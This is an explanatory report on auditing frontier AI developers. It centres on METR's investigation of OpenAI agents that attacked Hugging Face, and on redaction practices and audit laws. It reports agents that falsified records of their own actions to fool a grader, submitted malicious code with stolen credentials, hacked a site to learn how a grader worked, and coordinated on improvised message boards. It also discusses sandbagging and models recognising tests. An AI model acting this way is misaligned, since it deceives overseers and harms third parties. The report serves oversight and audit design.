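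The transcripts did not give the time of each action, which made it hard to establish the order of events. METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. It tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The tests over-represented stretches with many known times, though, and the worst error was about nine hours. METR therefore chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for their exact times, which were within a few minutes of METR's estimates. Because METR chose the actions itself, OpenAI could not supply only the times that matched.

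A less familiar problem was that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. According to their written reasoning, they wanted to fool the automated grader, and METR found little sign that they were trying to fool people. Every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none. It could have missed falsification that was well hidden, but it thought this unlikely because it would have expected to see some cases between crude experiments and perfect concealment.

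METR had a similar doubt about the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained extensive control of the system that held it, so the agents could have deleted or edited messages before the copy was made. METR saw that agents had tried this earlier and failed, and it thought they had little reason to do it, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

Auditors can't assume that a log is reliable just because no person at the company has altered it, since the developer's AI agents may have done so. A developer can make tampering harder by storing logs on a separate system that its agents cannot reach, and by regularly sending hashes of them to an outside party. For logs that predate these protections, the auditor has to look for traces of the same events in systems that the agents did not control.

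### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts that long in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran 12 searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. Instances of the model, often working in large teams, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples and read selected passages, but conceded that they had to rely heavily on the model's conclusions. They did not have time to read much of the output from some searches.

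The model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance of the model replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents had approved it.

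GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators had six days to cover a lot of material, and METR said the work would have been completely infeasible without AI. But a finding such as "agents rarely considered deceiving people" is weaker when it depends on a search by a model that might be lenient towards those agents.

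A model from another company might be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's product read the reasoning of its secret research model. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, though it might be less capable. Investigators should also read a random sample of transcripts before they see the AI's verdict on them, so that it does not influence their own.

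They could also measure how much the AI misses by planting known cases. METR's early search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search designed to find them produced the 96 cases, but missed several that METR knew about. If the investigators had inserted 50 realistic falsifications and the search had found 40, the detection rate of 80% would imply about 120 real cases in total. With only 50 planted cases, the true rate could be from 66% to 90%, so the total could be between about 107 and 145. This calculation assumes that the search raises no false alarms and that the real cases are as easy to find as the planted ones, though the subtlest real cases are probably harder.

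### Repeating the key results

An auditor would normally rerun the most important tests, but METR could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after a break-in, but it prevented METR from testing whether the model would have behaved better with solvable tasks or a different prompt. OpenAI could have kept a copy on an isolated system and had its own staff run the investigators' experiments there.

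The exact prompt would matter for any such experiment, and Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left it out. METR summarised the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other method.

After the attack, OpenAI ran experiments and reported that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products. OpenAI's public summary refers to the ChatGPT setup, but its technical report refers to Codex, its coding product, and describes the experiments as preliminary. An auditor would need to find out which setup OpenAI used before trying to repeat the result.

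An auditor without access to the model can still compare published figures. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which would be at least 269 of the 898 tasks if each task counts equally. Yet OpenAI reported that its models had failed to produce a correct answer for only 198. The estimate may be too high, or some of the "correct" answers may have come from cheating, since OpenAI's grader checked only for the right flag and not for how the agent had obtained it. An auditor should read a sample of the successful transcripts before accepting the score as a measure of hacking ability.

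OpenAI also stated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. An auditor would want to know whether the current system was also tuned with that hindsight, because if it was, detecting this incident would be little evidence that it could detect the next one. In a separate review published in October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

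### When a model recognises the test

Complete and genuine test records can still mislead an auditor if the model recognises that it is being tested. During a test of its conduct, the model might avoid harmful actions that it would take elsewhere. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of its ability, for example because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence that models reason at length about how a test works. After gaining internet access, some agents read the ExploitGym paper and code and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was correct. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about the mechanism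 of its training or evaluation in order to get a higher reward. But OpenAI's version of the grader never checked the agents' method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

These agents were trying to raise their scores, so the attack is not evidence of deliberate underperformance. But a model trying to lower its score could reason about the grader in the same way, and an auditor can look for such plans in the model's written reasoning. METR searched for signs that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader and found none. That is encouraging, but a model may also recognise that it is being tested without writing this down, which is why Anthropic looked for signs of such awareness in the internal computations of Claude Mythos Preview.

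Evaluation awareness can make a large test almost uninformative. Suppose Northgate runs 300 trials in which Tern 2 could sabotage a user's code, and it never does. If Tern 2 recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 30 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on its sabotage rate in such cases rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every trial, the test sets no limit on that rate.

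Auditors can make a test harder for a model to recognise by basing it on real tasks and giving it the same tools and instructions that staff or customers use. Fine-tuning or a larger budget can help reveal hidden ability, though Taylor and colleagues found that even fine-tuning is not reliable.

Records of ordinary use and training are also valuable because nobody staged them for the auditor. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, two months before the attack, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. An auditor reading the training records could have found this behaviour without designing a test for it.

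### Interviewing staff

METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It asked what they thought of the agents' behaviour. It also asked how they had put the datasets together, which helped it judge what could be missing. Several said that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions. METR reported both points, but investigating the effect of training was outside its scope.

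The most useful interviews for auditing a decision would be with the people who made it. In this case, OpenAI decided to resume its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after repairing the server that agents had broken into. Its technical report says that responders had linked unusual activity to an ExploitGym test on 27 June and found agents using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. But the report also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board when OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July.

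Both statements could be true if the June finding never reached those leaders. An auditor would ask the on-call staff whom they had told, and ask the leaders what they had read before the tests resumed. Ideally, the auditor would interview them separately, then compare their answers with messages from the time. METR's seven questions covered the agents' conduct and the test itself, so METR did not investigate how OpenAI's staff had responded.

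### Recording what nobody could check

An auditor should record each gap next to the conclusion it weakens. A general warning that "some data was unavailable" does not tell readers whether to doubt the timing of an event or the whole report. METR's main gaps could be set out like this:

| Conclusion | Main evidence | What METR could not check or rule out |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Messages traced to transcripts | Whether a small number of relevant agents were missing from the transcripts |
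| Agents seldom tried to deceive people | Searches by GPT-5.6 Sol | Whether the model overlooked or played down such attempts |
| All the falsification was small-scale | A search of 1,300 transcripts | Falsification that left no trace |
| Impossible tasks encouraged cheating | The agents' reasoning and the design of ExploitGym | How training had produced the tendency, which was out of scope |

METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope. METR's work therefore does not confirm OpenAI's account, even though the two reports appeared on the same day.

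The terms of publication can create gaps too. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from the redactions it marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

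METR was unusually frank about the pressure this created. It acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims. Readers can't tell from this which passages METR would otherwise have written more harshly. An auditor could make such changes easier to check by giving an independent third party a copy of the draft before the company comments on it.

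## What the public gets to read

A developer can learn a great deal from an audit without the public learning anything. Northgate might find out that Tern 2's filter has a hole, fix it, and announce only that "independent experts reviewed the model". After testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies in its Frontier Risk pilot, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence that METR could release.

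Private feedback lets a developer fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, but customers and lawmakers who rely on an audit also need a way to judge how much it proves. If evaluators publish only a verdict, these readers can't tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, accepts that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions.

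Cotra gives two further reasons. Rival companies find it socially and legally hard to share safety methods in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public documents. Scientists outside the industry also need the evidence to help set safety standards, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than company staff do.

### Audit cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a standard list of the background information that should accompany an evaluation. They drew the list from 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with 10 experts. They then scored 20 reports on frontier models published between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

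| Feature of an audit card | What it should tell the reader | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Expertise, track record and possible biases | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the auditor tested, for what use, and when the result becomes obsolete | 1.25 |
| Method | How the test worked and how to interpret its scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | View of the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
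| Integrity | Who chose the auditor, who paid, and on what terms | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

An audit card should also justify the auditor's choices and state the assumptions and limitations. Most of the reports did some of this, usually in general terms. Only 7 of the 20 gave any information about access or resources, and only 3 about how the auditors were chosen or paid. Those 3 mostly described the people hired to provide a human score for comparison. No report stated what change to the model would make its results obsolete.

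The scores measure how fully a report describes the work, so a report that says nobody reviewed it can get full marks for review. Many of the 20 reports were developers' own papers, which had no outside auditor to select, so a low integrity score is less damning for them. But seven were by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and all seven scored zero for integrity.

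Some evaluators now disclose much more, which lets readers judge the effort behind a conclusion. METR's November 2026 study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

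Staufer and colleagues concede that audit cards take time to write and that an auditor could falsify one. Their interviewees also said that policymakers read evaluation reports only at a high level. A long technical report therefore needs a short public finding that makes sense on its own.

### A sample finding

A public finding on a deployment decision should include details such as the access the developer refused, the passages it cut and any disagreements. Northgate's auditor could fit all of this on one page.

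| Limited review | Release of Tern 2 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Northgate's approval, on 4 May, of the sale of Tern 2 to customers |
| Scope | The version on sale, its filter and the approval records. The review excluded training and Northgate's internal use of the model |
| Assurance level | AAL-1 (limited) |
| Auditor and funding | Five people, whom a university panel chose. Northgate paid a fixed fee of $450,000 in advance and has no other business with them |
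| Access granted | 25 working days; outputs with safeguards off, reasoning traces and probabilities; fine-tuning; logs of every test; interviews with the release committee |
| Access refused | The model's activations |
| Version | **Supported, high confidence.** The hashes of the tested model and the model on sale matched |
| Hacking ability | **Supported, moderate confidence.** With a larger budget and fine-tuning, Tern 2 completed 26 of 40 simulated intrusions. Northgate's limit is 29. The auditor could not rule out deliberate underperformance |
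| Filter | **Unsupported.** It missed 2 of 300 attack requests, so the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. Northgate had claimed less than 1% |
| Bypass | **Not refuted, low confidence.** Two skilled teams each failed to find one in 40 hours |
| Comparison | **Supported, moderate confidence.** Tern 2 completed two more intrusions than the best public model. Whether that is acceptable is a matter of judgement |
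| Approval | **False.** The committee signed after the tests, but its papers omitted one engineer's written objection |
| Disagreements | Northgate considers the two missed requests harmless. One of the five auditors would have rated the hacking claim unsupported without access to activations |
| Cuts | Northgate removed the wording of the two missed requests and the size of the training run. Neither cut affects a verdict |
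| Expiry | After six months, or earlier if Northgate changes the weights, filter, tools or system prompt, or if anyone publishes a bypass |

The page does not include an overall pass, because an auditor at this level has too little evidence to declare the release safe. Readers can see which parts of Northgate's case held up and decide how much the failures matter to them.

### How a small cut can mislead

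Northgate's two cuts are reasonable because readers still learn that the filter missed two requests, without attackers learning what those requests were. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato similarly listed what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato added that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers have to trust METR on that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

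Other cuts to the Tern 2 page would be shorter and do more damage. Suppose Northgate removed the number of requests and stated only that the filter had blocked 99.3% of them. That percentage could come from 2 misses in 300 requests or from 20 in 3,000. With 20 misses in 3,000, the 95% upper bound would be about 0.97%, and the auditor could have accepted the claim of "less than 1%". Without the number of requests, a reader can't tell whether the claim passed.

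Replacing "26 of 40" with "below the limit" would hide how close Tern 2 came to the limit, since the same words would fit a model that completed 5 intrusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar case, a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

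The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers no way to tell 1.97 from 1.2. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers learned of this disagreement only because METR could see the private version and publish its own opinion.

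If Northgate cut the line about refused access, the finding on hacking ability would seem more certain than it is. Cutting the statement that the audit excluded internal use would let Northgate advertise the audit as covering the whole company. Removing the finding about the missing objection would be worst, because readers would then believe the committee had all the facts when it approved the release.

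### Who decides what to cut

Someone has to judge whether each cut to the published text protects a secret or a reputation. An auditor and a developer can choose among four main rules, or combine them.

| Rule | Trade secrets | Hazardous detail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer approves the text | Well protected | Well protected, if the developer recognises the hazard | The developer can remove criticism too |
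| The developer may cut only listed categories | Protected if the list covers them | Protected if the list covers it | A broad category can cover most of the evidence |
| A neutral party settles disputes | One more outsider sees them | One more outsider sees it, and must be able to judge the danger | Few people have the expertise and both sides' trust |
| A regulator gets everything and the public gets a summary | As safe as the regulator's systems | As safe as the regulator's systems, and the regulator can act on it | The public still depends on the summary |

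Letting a company approve the whole text is hard to justify once an auditor knows how to handle secrets. It is better to let the company remove only material that falls within a narrow list of categories. Northgate's list might cover unreleased training methods, working attacks, customers' data and the names of junior staff, and it should rule out embarrassment and legal liability as grounds for a cut. A cap on quantity, such as OpenAI's limit of 30 quotes from its agents' reasoning, is a poor substitute because it removes harmless evidence along with sensitive evidence.

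The two kinds of secret also need different treatment, because a flaw in a filter stops being dangerous once the developer has fixed it, while a training method loses its value when competitors discover it. Northgate could immediately publish a hash of the uncut report and agree to restore each removed passage by a set date or explain why it still can't.

A neutral party could settle arguments over individual passages. METR partly filled this role in 2025, when it compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk and found the cuts justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). But METR had no power to restore the cuts, and it is not fully neutral because it depends on Anthropic for access. Not every review includes this check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February report relied substantially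 on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

A neutral arbitrator would have to guard secrets as carefully as the auditor does. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The arbitrator could work under similar rules. A deadline of perhaps ten working days would keep Northgate from using a dispute to delay an unwelcome report.

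Sending everything to a regulator would let someone with public authority check the auditor's reasoning. According to PulseAugur's summary, a METR note on disclosure suggests sharing different amounts with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The note also warns that disclosure could leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks. If a regulator gets the full report and the public gets a summary, as Illinois requires, the auditor should write the summary, because a developer could soften "unsupported" to "areas for improvement".

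### The talks over editorial control

Developers have promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish than they first offered. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A third person, who knew of earlier dealings, said arguments arise because the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

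According to Stan's summary of the Reuters account, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said those it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. Stan adds that Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by new firms until those firms understand its models. Accenture has some of the closest business ties to Anthropic of any evaluator. If it counts as a new firm, it would also have less control over its own report than METR has. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

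Reuters also saw a contract that, according to Stan, states that laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Such a term would be very generous, and it is hard to reconcile with the terms of METR's November study, which let Anthropic cut any non-public information. It may apply only to certain details or evaluators, so evaluators in general may not have this freedom.

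### A verdict without most of its evidence

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's new access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. The November study shows how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. METR could disclose whether its published conclusions depended on anything Anthropic had cut. They did, because Anthropic had cut most of METR's best evidence. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", so Anthropic arguably kept it.

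METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate. The public evidence included scores on an index of model capabilities, from which METR calculated 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Readers can check that "around twice" is compatible with these numbers, but they can't work out how far the hidden evidence should move them from 1.4 towards 2, because much of it, METR noted, had several plausible interpretations. They have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra had hoped to avoid.

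METR reduced the problem by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its cuts removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a real concern, because a study of how a company speeds up its research will contain its methods. Evidence about a deployment decision should be easier to publish, since the times of signatures and the number of failed tests would help a competitor very little.

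A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the cuts. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the uncut report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. A voluntary audit therefore does not guarantee that even a parliament will see the evidence.

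### What auditors leave out themselves

Rules about redactions apply only to what the auditor has written down. In METR's Frontier Risk pilot, the companies received a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026). But METR disclosed that it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

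Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an auditor who needs to be invited back may judge unflattering claims to be weaker than flattering ones. The auditor can guard against this by setting the same standard of evidence for both in advance.

The companies' right to leave the pilot silently could also distort the public record. If most unfavourable audits disappeared this way, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is. Northgate's auditor should therefore announce the audit's scope and expected publication date when it begins, so that people notice if no report appears.

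### Signs of an empty report

A reader with no technical training can still recognise many reports that contain little information:

- The auditor declares that the model passed but does not identify the version, the use or the standard.
- The report has no statement of what the developer cut. "Nothing" is a perfectly good answer, but silence could mean anything.
- It lists the access the auditor received and omits what the auditor asked for and did not get.
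- Percentages appear without the number of tests, or a result is "below the threshold" without the score.
- The only public account is the developer's press release, with a quote from the auditor.
- Nobody explains who chose the auditor, who paid and whether the two companies do other business.
- The conclusion has no expiry date and no list of changes that would cancel it.
- Every claim receives the same confidence, even though some rest on logs and others on interviews.

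One of these omissions may be an oversight, and the reader can ask the auditor about it. If the auditor says the contract forbids an answer, the public report should have disclosed that restriction.

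## Laws and pledges that require audits

A developer can end a voluntary audit whenever it wants. Northgate could refuse to publish the finding that its filter claim is unsupported, or choose another auditor for Tern 3. A law can remove those options by requiring an audit, guaranteeing access and attaching a consequence to a bad result. Most lawmakers have so far required developers to publish a safety framework, but not to let an outsider check that they follow it. Illinois does require outside audits, but they don't begin until January 2028.

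### Seven instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Coverage | Who picks the auditor | Guaranteed access | Publication | Consequence of an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | No audit required | None | Safety framework; a report on each new model | No audit; fines of up to $1 million per violation of the law |
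| **Illinois's SB 315**, signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer | Set by the law's access rules | A summary; the state gets more | Mainly publicity |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | No audit required | None | Safety framework | No audit; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
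| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice**, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer picks evaluators; the European Commission can appoint its own | "Appropriate" access for evaluators; the Commission can demand source code | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer |
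| **FRONTIER Act**, a bill in the US House | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending over three years | The developer; the largest must choose a licensed organisation | All information reasonably necessary, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | Fines for breaking its own framework; emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk |
| **ASSURE Act**, a California bill introduced in December 2026 | Developers that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research | The state | Evaluators work inside the company | Builds on SB 53 | The state can issue emergency orders |
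| **White House accord**, dates agreed December 2026 | Six companies | The company | None specified | None specified | None specified |

A draft federal bill by Anthropic is missing from the table because the company is revising it.

The thresholds leave out different companies. California, New York and Illinois set theirs by revenue, so a laboratory could spend billions on a powerful model, use it internally and avoid the strictest duties until its revenue reached the threshold. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap because its audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. The ASSURE Act counts only spending, which makes more sense for risks that begin before a company has customers.

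### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

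The reason is the law's definition of an incident. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the attack injured nobody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt, and the agents took Hugging Face's data, not weights.

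The remaining category, which is more arguable, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records, though METR found that they were trying to fool an automated grader. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to strengthen SB 53, calls it unclear whether the attack met the threshold.

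A mandatory report would still have told the public little. CalMatters (2025) notes that nobody can obtain incident reports through public-records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may redact trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish its own report on incidents. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

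California's SB 53 does not require an audit. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required one every year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, large developers only have to describe any third-party involvement in their assessments, so a developer that involved no third parties can comply by saying so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state will catch only fairly egregious violations.

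*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), takes a more favourable view. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and collects evidence for later laws. Several contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that implements SB 53, which is a possible conflict of interest.

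This defence depends on the law producing evidence. Lawmakers can learn a lot about failing controls from near misses, but an incident threshold based on injury excludes most of them. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to strengthen outside assessment.

### Illinois audits promises, not safety

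Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the law, auditors will check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. The law firm Akerman compares the law to federal securities rules, which require a company to disclose its risks but don't have the government decide whether its shares are a good buy. SB 315 does not, on its face, let Illinois decide which models are good or bad.

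This makes the audit easier, because the auditor does not need to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the auditor could miss the most important problem at Northgate. Tern 2 has the filter that Northgate's framework requires, so an auditor who checked only that rule could pass the company without testing how well the filter works. Leaving the objection out of the committee's papers would be a breach only if the framework required staff to include it.

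Audits of this kind also give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate. Competition and public criticism may limit this, but a state that wants to prevent it has to set its own minimum requirements.

New York was nearly the first to require audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that an early version of the RAISE Act included an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

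### The European Union's reserve powers

The European Union has the strongest powers already in force. Its AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, even those that, like Meta, declined to sign the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained enforcement powers in August 2026.

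The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

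The Commission has to decide to use these powers, so they do not amount to a regular audit. Ordinary outside checks come from the code, which requires signatories to use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, therefore overstated developers' freedom when it argued against audits in New York partly on the grounds that the code lets them choose internal assessments instead of external ones. But qualified evaluators are scarce, so the exception for failed searches could excuse many developers. The evaluators test the model and do not have to check who approved its release, or why.

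### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

The most detailed proposal for audits in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks, as in Illinois. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. It is unclear whether "financial interest" would cover a relationship like Anthropic's with Accenture, a major user of Anthropic's products.

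Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a second check. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Its assessment would cover internal use, and it would report at least every six months.

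If an IVO found a serious weakness, the procedure would be:

1. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do.
3. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
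5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it has to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Commerce Department could also review a redaction that officials considered too broad. Voluntary audits usually lack this independent check.

The procedure has a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. Suppose an IVO recommends a better filter for Tern 2, and Northgate replies that it will do nothing. The bill sets penalties for refusing access, missing deadlines and making false statements, but none specifically for rejecting a recommendation. Later regulations might require corrective action. A developer that broke its own framework, however, could owe up to $1 million a day. A company could therefore face a clearer penalty for breaking a strong framework than for following a weak one, although federal minimum standards would limit how weak a framework could be.

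The Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use to address imminent catastrophic risks. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

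The bill drops California's requirement of death or injury, so it would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack if the attack counted as a loss of control. However, officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to a dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold.

If passed, the bill would override state laws on audits, disclosure and incident reports, including those of California, New York and Illinois. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. OpenAI endorsed parts of it in September, including mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors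 will have to reintroduce it. Developers would have a year from enactment to hire their first annual auditor, so if the bill became law in mid-2027, the first audits it requires might come later than those Illinois would have required.

### Anthropic's draft, California's bill and the White House accord

Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative in a confidential draft bill, which became public in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, describes the draft. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

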